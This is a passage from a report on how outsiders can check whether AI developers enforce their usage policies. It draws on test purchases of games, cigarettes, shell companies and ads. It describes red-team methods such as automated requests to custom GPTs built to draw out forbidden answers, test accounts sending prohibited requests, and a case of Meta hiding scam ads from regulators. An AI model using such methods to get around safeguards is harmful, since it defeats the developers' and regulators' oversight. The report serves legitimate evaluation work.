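| Anthropic | No targeting of individual voters using personal data | No such rule | Fewer violations |
| Anthropic | Automatically generated content for publication needs human review and a disclosure that AI was involved | No longer on the list of high-risk uses | Fewer violations |
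| Anthropic | No section on manipulating the sources of AI answers | A ban on doing so, for example with networks of fake websites | More violations |
| OpenAI | Human review for "high-stakes decisions" in listed areas | Human review for high-stakes actions, including decisions, in areas such as those listed | Unclear |

A website that published automated news without human review could have broken Anthropic's rules on November 11 and complied with them on November 12. If there were many such sites, the prevalence of violations at Anthropic would have fallen overnight.

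The change to OpenAI's rule shows why comparing only a few words is risky. The old rule required human review of automated "decisions". The new one refers to "actions", which sounds narrower but is defined to include decisions, transactions and other steps. The new text also presents the listed areas as examples. However, it limits the rule to steps that "materially affect" a person's rights, safety or other important interests, which may exclude some cases. In its summary of the revision, OpenAI said only that it had "clarified" the requirements.

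Even careful readers disagree about wording like this. For *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) had two people read the consumer terms of each of six AI services and answer 59 standard questions. In 57 cases one reader reported something the other did not, and in 29 they gave different answers. A colleague with experience of legal terms then settled each disagreement.

The study compared services at one date, but its method would also work for two versions of the same policy. The readers would start from saved copies, which are easy to find because Anthropic keeps its old policies online and OpenAI links to its previous version. They would match each old rule with its replacement and record whether the rule had become broader, narrower or neither.

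They could also write 100 examples of possible uses, including Lark Street's dossiers, and decide which ones each version of the policy forbids. If the old version forbids 60 and the new one 52, the developer has loosened its rules overall, even if it has announced many new prohibitions.

When a developer changes its usage policy, it can apply the old and new versions to the same sample of accounts, much as companies restate old results after changing their accounting methods. If reviewers find 50 violators under the old rules and 38 under the new ones, the drop of 12 came entirely from the change in wording.

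A company may loosen a rule for reasons other than revenue. Anthropic said in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that it relaxed its restrictions on political content because the old ones had blocked legitimate research and writing. A broad ban could plausibly do that, and a company that removes an overly broad rule may enforce the remaining ones better. Stricter rules can also serve a company's commercial interests. OpenAI's 2026 revision includes a detailed ban on customers using its models to train substitutes for them, which protects OpenAI from competitors.

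The best evidence of why a developer relaxed a rule would be how much it stood to gain. Before making the change, the developer could record how many customers it had flagged under that rule and how much they were paying. Money would be an unlikely reason for the change if those customers provided 0.01% of revenue, but a more plausible one if they provided 3%, and the developer would then need to explain its decision more fully.

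## What test purchases have shown in other industries

Most of the measures described so far depend on records that only the developer holds. An outsider can get some evidence without those records by posing as a customer who breaks the rules and seeing whether the seller refuses. Government agencies, academics and journalists have made test purchases of video games, cigarettes, anonymous companies and advertising. Test orders have also exposed weak screening by sellers of synthetic DNA.

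### Teenagers buying adult-rated games

American entertainment companies rate their own products. A video game rated M, for example, is meant for people aged 17 and over, and most large retailers have a policy against selling one to a younger child without a parent present. These policies are voluntary, like an AI developer's usage policy.

In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began testing theaters and stores by sending in unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds. For its 2003 survey, teenagers visited 899 theaters and stores in 39 states, tried to buy something, and noted whether the cashier asked their age. Only 24% of cashiers selling games asked. The table gives the share of purchase attempts that succeeded.

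| Product | 2000 | 2003 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 85% | 69% | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| CDs labeled as explicit | 85% | 83% | 56% | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 46% | 36% | 35% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | not tested | 81% | about half | 54% | 38% | 30% |

The retailers' trade association, the Entertainment Merchants Association, later recalled that the industry had been "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results. Head offices had apparently written policies without knowing whether cashiers followed them.

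Sellers varied widely around these averages. In the 2005 survey, the FTC found that national sellers let 35% of the teenagers buy an M-rated game, while regional and local sellers let 63% do so. The FTC (2008) also published results for each large chain by name. GameStop sold M-rated games in 6% of 66 attempts, and Hollywood Video in 40% of 15. With only 15 attempts, Hollywood Video's rate could owe a lot to chance, but naming the chain at least allowed a parent or journalist to ask it about the result.

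A chain could also be strict about one product and lax about another. In its 2012 survey, the FTC found that Target refused to sell an M-rated game in all 37 attempts but sold R-rated DVDs, which are also meant for people aged 17 and over, in 51% of attempts. Testing only games would have made Target's enforcement look perfect. Likewise, an AI developer's good result on one rule would be weak evidence that it enforces the others.

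### Cigarettes, and states that test themselves

The US has tested tobacco sellers on a much larger scale. A 1992 law, the Synar Amendment, requires every state to ban tobacco sales to minors and to check compliance each year through unannounced visits to a random sample of shops. Random sampling prevents states from selecting the shops they expect to obey. Each state must keep the share of shops that sell to minors below 20%. According to *Illegal tobacco sales to youth on the decline* (2012), a state that did not comply with the requirements could lose 40% of its federal grant for preventing and treating substance abuse.

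The national violation rate fell from 40.1% in 1997 to 8.5% in 2011, and was 9.6% in 2018, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the program, credits it with the improvement.

But the states ran the tests themselves, and they stood to lose grant money if the results were bad. *Synar Amendment Implementation* (2001), an investigation by GAO, Congress's audit office, found weaknesses in the states' inspections that made their violation rates less reliable and harder to compare. The Southeast Missourian's *Congress told of youth smoking law problems* reported that some states relied heavily on 14- and 15-year-old buyers, whom shops are more likely to turn away, and that SAMHSA had not verified the states' data. The investigators warned that the threat of losing grants could encourage states to understate violations.

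The results of test purchases depend heavily on the buyer's age. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?* (Lee, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) reviews 47 studies of undercover tobacco purchases. In one of them, from Massachusetts, shops sold to 4.2% of 13-year-olds and 30.5% of 16-year-olds. A state whose shops sold at those rates would fail the 20% limit if it sent only 16-year-olds, but would pass with about 17% if it sent equal numbers of both ages, even though the shops' behavior was the same.

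The states, rather than the shops, now had the conflict of interest. An AI developer that designed its own test purchases would face the same temptation, and it could have its testers pose as a kind of prohibited customer that its systems were certain to catch.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property. Most have lawful uses, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is well suited to laundering money. International rules therefore require that authorities be able to find the owner, so in practice the firms that sell shell companies have to collect proof of identity from customers.

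In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients require identity documents. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in the consultants' names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. In each email, the consultant said he wanted to form a company, limit his taxes and liability, and keep the matter confidential, and he asked what identity documents he would need. The researchers had no official list of these firms to sample from, so they used web searches to find as many as they could.

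They then varied the customer. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. They assigned the versions to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the customer.

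Among the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identity documents at all, and 48% did not ask for the certified documents that the researchers believed the rules required. The researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries before one offered an untraceable company, though the governments of rich countries had spent years criticizing tax havens for secrecy.

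Firms were supposed to look harder at riskier customers, but in the international sample 8.9% offered an untraceable company to the consultant who looked corrupt, and 8.7% offered one to the low-risk consultant. The figure for the apparent terrorist was 5.4%. A test with only one kind of customer would not have shown whether firms treated riskier customers differently. If an AI developer treated Lark Street exactly as it treated a firm that wanted invoice templates, that would suggest it wasn't assessing customers' risk.

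Some emails reminded firms of the rules, which made almost no difference, so ignorance was probably not the problem. But when emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rules, offers of untraceable companies fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Mentioning penalties from the international body that sets the rules had no clear effect, perhaps because American firms feared the tax authority more.

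About half of the international firms and three-quarters of the American ones never answered. Counting that silence as refusal would make the firms look more careful than they were, because most of it had nothing to do with caution. When the researchers wrote again to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that message too.

Unlike the FTC's tests, the experiment stopped before any purchase, so some firms that asked for no documents by email might have asked for them later. The researchers stopped there partly because signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime. They also destroyed the information that identified each firm. This protected people who had unknowingly taken part in research, but it meant that customers and regulators could not learn which firms had failed.

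### Running banned advertisements on Facebook

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who had reported on Meta's internal documents, ran his own test in November 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes republished his account. He built a flimsy website for an invented cryptocurrency business, "Jeff Horwitz Research", and wrote an ad asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta bans ads for get-rich-quick schemes.

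He contacted three agencies that resell access to Meta's advertising system, using his real name. Meta had certified Bluefocus, in Vietnam, and Green Orange, in Hong Kong, as "Badged Partners", but not Uproas, in Estonia. All three asked whether he planned to follow Meta's rules. He said he didn't and sent them the ad. None refused, though they charged a slightly higher commission. Each set up an account within hours, for $30 or less in cryptocurrency. Two of the accounts came through leading Chinese partners of Meta, whose ads are protected from immediate removal.

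Meta began approving the ads within 20 minutes. Its AI tool also suggested lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", which Horwitz declined to use. His ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and more than three dozen wrote to him, including a man in North Carolina who had been up all night looking for work. Horwitz told them that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

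The test is more informative because Meta could evidently block advertisers like Horwitz. In an early trial without a protected account, he confirmed that Meta's systems could shut down flagged ads immediately. Meta also would not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires it to verify advertisers.

Still, a test of three agencies can't show how common the problem is, especially since Horwitz looked for agencies willing to break the rules. He also told the agencies, but not Meta, what he intended to do, so the test is stronger evidence against them than against Meta. Meta's own failure was to certify two of the agencies and then approve the ads. Bluefocus told Reuters that it does not run banned ads. A day later, someone using its official WhatsApp account offered Horwitz $500 to help create fake American accounts.

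Meta had already paid for a similar test in 2024, when it hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned ads. A consultant from the firm posed as a customer and spoke to a specialist who placed ads for clients. The specialist said, "Violation or not, it doesn't make much difference for us." Propellerfish reported that buying accounts was "trivially easy" and that Meta's own conduct was encouraging corruption. It found TikTok stricter and said Google required thorough identity checks.

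That report stayed inside Meta until Reuters obtained it, and more than a year later Horwitz could still buy accounts easily. When Reuters presented its own findings, Meta deleted its public directory of partners and began reviewing the program before the article appeared. Meta responded quickly to the prospect of publication, although deleting the directory may only make bad agencies harder to find.

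### Did the tests change how sellers behaved?

Teenagers' success rate in buying M-rated games fell by 72 percentage points between 2000 and 2012. The FTC's testing probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the FTC tested music stores in the same surveys and they improved much less. Between 2008 and 2009, sales of explicit CDs rose from 56% to 72% of attempts.

Game retailers had other reasons to improve. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) noted that nearly all of them used systems that prompted cashiers to ask for photo ID. Most also belonged to an industry council that, according to the FTC, sent its own mystery shoppers to members twice a year. The FTC's embarrassing early results may have led the industry to adopt these measures, in which case the tests deserve some of the credit. But music stores got the same embarrassing results and changed little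 for years.

The effect of naming companies is also hard to isolate. In 2009 the FTC singled out Toys "R" Us for selling M-rated games in 44% of attempts. In the next survey, the rate was 10%. Shame may have contributed to the drop, but the chain that does worst in one survey has probably been a little unlucky and will tend to do better in the next anyway. Target's DVD results were public as well, and it still sold R-rated DVDs in 65% of attempts in 2008, 61% in 2010–11 and 51% in 2012.

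A Swedish study provides better evidence because it had a comparison group. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* (Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán, 2022) reports secret tests of 257 randomly selected shops around Stockholm in 2017 and again in 2019. The buyers were 18, the legal age, but looked younger and carried no ID. Between the two rounds, some municipalities warned shops that checks were coming, sent in their own test buyers, and discussed the result with the clerk, the manager and the owner. The municipalities could not use the results to punish anyone.

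In the municipalities that ran these checks, the share of shops that refused to sell rose from 70.4% to 95.8%, while elsewhere it rose from 80.9% to 85.2%. A general trend toward stricter shops would explain the smaller increase but not most of the larger one.

However, the municipalities were not assigned at random. Feltmann and colleagues also moved two of them between groups after learning which had actually carried out the checks, and the more diligent municipalities might have improved anyway. Another flaw probably made the checks seem less effective. Only boys tried to buy cigarettes in the comparison area in 2019, and Lee and colleagues found that shops tend to refuse boys at least as often as girls, so the comparison shops may have looked stricter than they were.

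The Stockholm result suggests that testing can work without fines when someone tells the seller what happened and what to fix. The shell-company experiment had no such follow-up. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a second round from 2020–21, in which 10% of approaches produced an offer of an untraceable company, up from 8.7% a decade earlier. Many countries had tightened their rules in the meantime. Refusals also rose, from 10.5% to 14.5%, and the researchers searched for firms differently in the second round, so the safest reading is that there was no clear improvement.

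One popular reform in that decade was a public register of companies' owners, but the British version did not check what people entered, and it listed one owner as a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The same researchers also found that countries' laws on paper in 2010 accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how their firms had behaved in the first round. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) extended the experiment to banks around the world and found that they also paid little attention to how risky a customer looked.

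Improvements can also fade. Feltmann and colleagues describe records from Columbus, Ohio, where shops asked for ID in 74% of checks just after the city began enforcing a new age limit of 21, but in 62% over the following year. In North Dakota, which has run Synar surveys for 28 years, the violation rate rose from 5.3% in 2019 to 16.6% in 2024, according to North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025*. The national age limit also rose to 21 in 2019, which may explain part of the increase. But the state's rate had changed sharply before that, falling from 17.9% in 2015 to 3.5% in 2016, so one year's result doesn't reliably predict the next.

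### Do sellers treat real customers the same way?

Most tobacco inspectors send a clean-cut teenager who doesn't smoke into a shop where nobody knows them, whereas real teenage smokers buy from shops where the clerk recognizes them. Lee and colleagues describe a California experiment in which teenagers first visited a shop four times to buy sweets or soda and chat with the clerk. When they then asked for cigarettes, their odds of getting them were 5.5 times those of strangers. At that ratio, a shop that sold to strangers 10% of the time would sell to teenagers the clerk recognized about 38% of the time.

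In another experiment, teenage smokers who dressed and behaved as they normally did had 5.7 times the odds of being sold cigarettes that non-smokers had when following the official script. The experiment covered only 160 shops, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 22. Colorado teenagers who were asked for proof of age got cigarettes 12.2% of the time if they showed a genuine ID showing they were underage and 1.9% of the time if they said they had none, so some clerks evidently asked for the ID without reading it.

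Inspectors often avoided realistic methods because they feared that shops would accuse them of entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offense they would not otherwise have committed. Lee and colleagues thought this fear was exaggerated, since a test buyer normally only offers the opportunity to commit an offense.

A fixed script makes results comparable over time and between shops, but it can also overstate how well shops follow the rules. The familiarity effect is a particular worry with AI developers because a tester usually has a new account, while a customer like Lark Street may have spent a year sending harmless requests and paying its bills on time. If a developer relaxes its checks for established customers, tests from new accounts will overstate its enforcement.

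A single visit can also mislead. In a Colorado study of 671 tobacco shops, about 16% sold to a minor on any one visit, but 25% did so on at least one of two visits. Results also depend on the buyer. Three boys testing the same kinds of shops in Worcester, Massachusetts, had success rates from 26.5% to 88.4%, and they became more successful with practice. Repeated visits by several buyers reduce both problems.

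Sellers may also learn how they are being tested. Regulators in Japan judged Meta partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its ads, for obvious scams. Meta's staff worked out which celebrity names and keywords people in Japan searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. In their documents, they described the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". In the last week of the effort, they found fewer than 100 such ads, and none in the final four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement.

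Stone, Meta's spokesman, said there was nothing misleading about this, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms. Those scams did stop, but a scam that used none of the popular search terms could have stayed up, and the regulators would have had no way of knowing. Meta added the method to what it called its "general global playbook".

Failing a test purchase is more informative than passing one. If a seller accepts a reporter who uses his real name and announces that he will break the rules, a practiced fraudster who hides his intentions should have no trouble getting in, whereas a seller that turns the reporter away might still accept a fraudster with a better disguise.

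Even an accurate pass rate can overstate how well an industry keeps prohibited customers out, because a customer refused by one seller can try another. Feltmann and colleagues cite research from seven European countries in which teenagers facing strict enforcement bought cigarettes from the small shops that still sold to them, or through other people. The FTC found that teenagers could use gift cards to buy adult-rated games online, avoiding the cashiers who had become strict. If 90% of the firms selling access to a model would refuse Lark Street, it would need to approach about ten of them, on average, to find one that wouldn't.

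## Running test purchases on an AI developer

An outsider can test whether an AI developer enforces its usage policy by opening an account, breaking the policy in a way that hurts nobody, and recording how the developer responds. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose especially little about how people use their models after release, so outsiders have few other ways to check enforcement. Testers also know that the developer hasn't privately exempted their account from the rules, which they can't know about a real customer's account.

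### Choosing what to test

A developer can stop a customer like Lark Street at sign-up, during talks with the sales team, after the customer starts sending forbidden requests, or when someone complains about a product the customer has built. Each of these points needs its own test.

| Target | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up checks | Applies for an account and gives a prohibited purpose wherever the form asks for one | The account opens |
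| Sales team | Writes as a buyer with a budget and a prohibited purpose | The seller offers a price without questioning the purpose |
| Action on accounts | Sends plainly prohibited requests for 30 days | The account still works on day 30 |
| Products built on the model | Finds or builds a product that breaks the rules, then reports it | The product still runs on the model 30 days later |

The sales test is the cheapest, and it can copy the design of the shell-company experiment. The tester writes as the head of a firm that compiles dossiers on activists for foreign police forces, and asks for a price. Other emails, assigned at random, change only the firm's purpose to a permitted one, or its budget from $5,000 a year to $2 million. One developer's sales team would notice a hundred such emails, so the test works better when they are spread across many developers, cloud companies and resellers.

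Testing how the developer responds to an account that breaks a rule takes longer. The tester first saves a copy of the current policy, since an older one may contain rules that no longer exist, such as Anthropic's former ban on targeting individual voters. The tester then writes requests that clearly break one rule, asks two people who know the policy to confirm this, and sends ten of them a day. The tester logs the date of every warning, slowdown, suspension and closure.

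Testers should not disguise their requests. If a developer misses a disguised violation, nobody can tell whether it failed to recognize the violation or recognized it and did nothing. If testers name the police force that is paying for the dossiers they request, the developer can't excuse inaction by saying it didn't recognize the violation.

A second group of accounts should send similar requests that the policy allows, such as biographies of characters in a novel. Closing 54 of 60 violating accounts is a good result if the developer closes none of the 60 permitted ones. If it also closes 50 of the permitted accounts, it is probably shutting down any new account with unusual traffic, including those of honest customers.

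### Why a refusal is not a ban

Many tests of AI models measure only what the model will write, so a company can do well on them without enforcing its usage policy against anyone.

Suppose Lark Street asks one developer's model for 100 dossiers and the model refuses 90 times, so Lark Street gets ten dossiers and keeps its account. Another developer's model writes all 100, but a reviewer closes the account that evening. On an output test, the first developer would score 90% and the second zero, even though only the second has stopped doing business with Lark Street.

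Refusals can also spoil an enforcement test. If the model refuses every request, the developer may reasonably decide that it has no grounds to close the account. Testers should therefore count refusals separately and choose a forbidden use that the model will usually help with. For instance, OpenAI prohibits real-money gambling, but a model would probably write advertising copy for an invented casino.

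### Testing custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

The largest tests of an AI usage policy have been on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions and files. Customers can publish them in OpenAI's GPT Store after a partly automated review.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 GPTs found by searching the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". A program sent each GPT five direct requests, which OpenAI's GPT-4o had written to suit that GPT's description. GPT-4o then judged the answers against a detailed version of OpenAI's rules. A GPT failed if any answer broke the rules, and 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed.

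| Kind of GPT | What OpenAI prohibited | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic | GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship | 98.0% |
| Academic | Academic dishonesty | About two-thirds |
| Cybersecurity | Compromising other people's privacy | 7.4% |

The overall figure depends on the search terms, so it doesn't mean that 58.7% of all GPTs in the store broke the rules. The automated judge agreed with a human on 39 of 40 answers, but even a 2.5% false alarm rate would give a fully compliant GPT about a 12% chance of failing at least one of five requests. A few such errors could explain much of the low cybersecurity result, but not the 98% result.

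The study mostly measured outputs. Rodriguez and colleagues sent ordinary GPT-4 the same requests they had sent to custom versions, using 688 sets of requests, and it got the same verdict as the custom version in 93% of cases. One maker advertised a popular GPT as a tool for summarizing documents, but it wrote a complete university essay on request. The maker had done nothing wrong, so closing their account would have been unfair.

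The romantic GPTs are different because OpenAI's rule forbade publishing them. A "girlfriend" GPT that anyone can find in the store has already passed whatever review OpenAI gave it, so this part of the study does provide evidence about enforcement. OpenAI had also had time to notice the problem. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) had listed virtual girlfriends and academic fraud among the store's risks after measuring 1,000 potentially risky GPTs, and a survey by the news site TechCrunch, summarized in *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, had found numerous apparent violations.

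Rodriguez and colleagues also told OpenAI what they had found, and its response is the study's most direct evidence about enforcement. OpenAI replied after five days, expressed interest, and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, even though it already had their evidence. They considered this unworkable for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs they had reported were gone, or 1.5% if they had reported all 459. Two weeks is a short time, and some of the seven may have disappeared for other reasons, since makers can delete their own GPTs.

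Automated testing was cheap. Writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs cost $10.06, or just over a cent each, whereas paying a person to spend five minutes on each would have cost about $1.25 per GPT. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) collected information on 119,274 GPTs and found several connected services gathering passwords, which OpenAI forbids. Testing that many GPTs automatically would cost about $1,500. OpenAI could afford to find possible violations this way, though it would still need people to check the results before removing anything.

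The researchers' own account would have made a good enforcement test. They used it to send roughly 3,900 requests meant to elicit forbidden answers, and they automated the requests, which itself broke OpenAI's terms. A tester who repeats the study should record whether OpenAI warns the account holder or closes the account.

### Talking teddy bears

Campaign groups have tested products that other companies build on AI models, especially toys. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) describes tests of four toys containing chatbots. Some talked in depth about sex and told the testers where a child could find matches or knives. One was a teddy bear called Kumma, which the Singapore company FoloToy built on an OpenAI model.

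OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. A spokesperson said in NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) that OpenAI's rules applied to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". The suspension shows that OpenAI will cut off a paying customer once its product is in the news, but not that OpenAI's monitoring works, because a consumer group found the violation by talking to a toy already on sale.

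Later tests have also mostly measured outputs. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, used test accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and judged 27% of AI toys' outputs unsuitable for children. In November 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A test that asks five separate questions, as the GPT study did, would miss failures that appear only after an hour of chat.

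PIRG's March 2026 test came closer to measuring enforcement. PIRG applied for developer access at five companies. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that one of the three was Anthropic's, so Anthropic's questions did not stop PIRG from building the chatbot there.

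How bad this is depends on each company's rules. OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and holds them responsible for protecting children, so it had no clear reason to reject PIRG. Google's failure to ask is more serious because it forbids developers to use its models in products for minors. PIRG also found at least five toys on sale that were advertised as running on Google's Gemini, but a toymaker may advertise a famous model that it doesn't use. And 15 minutes is too short to learn whether a company would have closed PIRG's account the following week.

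PIRG's findings also raised doubts about whether FoloToy had stayed banned. Months after the suspension, FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said its access remained revoked. FoloToy may have been lying about its model, or it may have returned under another name, and PIRG could not tell which. OpenAI could investigate further by buying one of the toys, giving it an unusual phrase to repeat, and searching its own traffic for that phrase.

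### How many accounts a test needs

PIRG tried each company once. If a tester gets through on a single try, that is decent evidence that the company accepts more than 5% of such applications, because at a 5% rate the try would fail 95% of the time. A single refusal is much less informative, because a company that lets in half of all prohibited customers would still refuse a tester half the time.

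To show that failures are rare, a tester needs many attempts. If the developer fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failure is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a developer enforces its policy in all *n* test purchases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, the upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit is about 5% after 60 tests without a failure and about 1% after 300. If the developer fails one of the 60 tests, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

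This assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If all 60 accounts send the same casino advertisements, a filter that catches one will probably catch the rest, and the tester has learned a lot about casinos and almost nothing about dossiers. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of tests:

effective tests = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of accounts that share a script, and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different scripts) to 1 (always the same). With six scripts, ten accounts per script and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 60 accounts provide only as much information as about 11 independent tests. Even if the developer passed every test, its failure rate could still be as high as 24%. Writing 60 different scripts is tedious, but it costs far less than opening hundreds more accounts.

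Comparing two groups takes more accounts. Suppose a developer closes 90% of violating accounts that spend little and 70% of those that spend a lot. A tester wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting this one if it does (80% power). The number of accounts needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 62

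The 0.8 and 0.2 are the average shares of accounts that the developer closes and keeps. The required number rises quickly as the difference shrinks:

| Small accounts closed | Large accounts closed | Accounts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20 |
| 90% | 70% | 62 |
| 90% | 80% | 199 |

### The price of looking like a big customer

Running 62 small accounts that each spend $50 a month for three months costs $9,300. If a large customer is one that spends $20,000 a month, running 62 large accounts for the same period costs $3.7 million.

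Test purchasers can't feasibly imitate the very largest customers. Imitating 62 customers that each spend $10 million a year would cost $155 million over three months. Anthropic also has only about 250 customers that large, so its sales staff would notice 62 more and expect to meet them.

A tester can reduce the cost by using fewer large accounts and more small ones. About 30 large accounts and 300 small ones give roughly the same power to detect the difference between 90% and 70% as 62 of each. At the same spending per account, the total falls from about $3.7 million to $1.8 million, which a regulator might be able to afford but a newspaper hardly could.

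The sales test is a cheaper way to learn something about how developers treat large customers, since a tester can mention a $2 million budget in an email without spending anything. If the sales team asks small buyers what they are building but sends large ones straight to a contract, the tester has found favoritism. But the test doesn't show how the developer treats a large customer a year later, when a salesperson's target includes its payments. To test that, a real company with a large, established account could volunteer to send some forbidden requests. Few companies would risk losing a service their business depends on, which is one reason to plant such tests with an auditor's knowledge instead.

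### Choosing violations that hurt nobody

A good test request breaks the developer's policy but would harm no one if fulfilled. For example, testers can ask for help with a casino that doesn't exist, or for dossiers on fictional activists and trips. They shouldn't ask for weapon designs or working malware, because any request that got through would create what the rule is meant to prevent. Some requests, such as those for sexual images of children, are illegal whatever the motive.

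A developer may be lax about casinos and strict about biological weapons, and it would be right to put its best reviewers on weapons. If it fails a casino test, outsiders therefore learn little about how it handles the most dangerous violations. They learn more about how it handles commercially attractive ones, where the customer looks like an ordinary business.

Testers can also accidentally harm bystanders. If they send forbidden requests through someone else's writing assistant, the developer may blame the assistant's maker and cut off all of its users. Testers should build their own product for the test or get the maker's consent. A published report should name the developer but not the salesperson who answered the testers' email, who may only have been following instructions.

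Testers can invent a purpose for a purchase, but they should not submit false papers to a developer's identity checks. Like the shell-company researchers, they should stop before signing anything in a false name. Testing the rules on company ownership would therefore require a real company with real owners.

### Breaking the terms in good faith

Even a careful tester will usually breach the developer's terms, since the test involves breaking a rule. The developer could close the tester's accounts or sue. Researchers therefore want a safe harbor, a promise from the developer not to ban or sue people who test a service in good faith.

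Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed two such commitments. The legal commitment would require a developer not to sue researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. The developer would also treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and waive any terms that prohibited the research. The technical commitment would require it to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone.

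Researchers had reason to worry about being suspended. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. A company that can find and ban a critic this quickly has at least some ability to find and ban customers who break its policies.

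The proposed technical commitment doesn't suit an enforcement test as it stands. If a developer exempts a tester's account from suspension, the tester can't learn whether the developer would have suspended it. The proposal also suggests giving approved organizations their own traceable access keys, which would cause a similar problem because the developer could see which accounts belonged to testers.

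In an enforcement test, the tester's protection from lawsuits and lost accounts should start after the developer has acted. Before sending the first request, the tester could give a university a sealed list of the accounts, the scripts and the end date. The developer would treat the accounts like any others. Once the test ended, the university would open the list, and the developer would restore the tester's ordinary accounts and agree not to sue. The sealed list would also stop testers from dropping accounts whose results they disliked. Testers would have to wait until the end to report what they found, which is acceptable only if the violations are harmless.

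Developers could object that every spammer would claim to be a researcher. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and if only 1% made that claim, it would have almost 4,000 claims to investigate. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects conduct, so it would not protect someone who broke the research rules. That is a good legal answer, but somebody still has to check the conduct. A list deposited in advance would settle most cases in minutes.

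Developers' policies offer enforcement testers limited protection. In March 2024, OpenAI's safe harbor covered "academic model safety research", a phrase it had added after reading a draft of the proposal. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research but kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. None of these clearly covers a journalist or regulator posing as a casino.

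Other terms discourage testing more directly. Torney (2025), answering senators' questions for Common Sense Media, pointed out that Meta's AI terms forbid users from overriding safety filters, which prevents outsiders from checking whether the filters protect teenagers. Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, prohibits people from misrepresenting their affiliation, and Google has a broad ban on "misleading activities". Such rules have a legitimate use against fraud, but they also cover an adult who poses as a 14-year-old to see what a chatbot will say.

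*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for safe harbors that apply only when auditors follow established best practices. This would deter careless testing, as long as developers can't decide on their own what counts as careful. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its enforcement could easily adopt such a rule now.

### When the company learns the test

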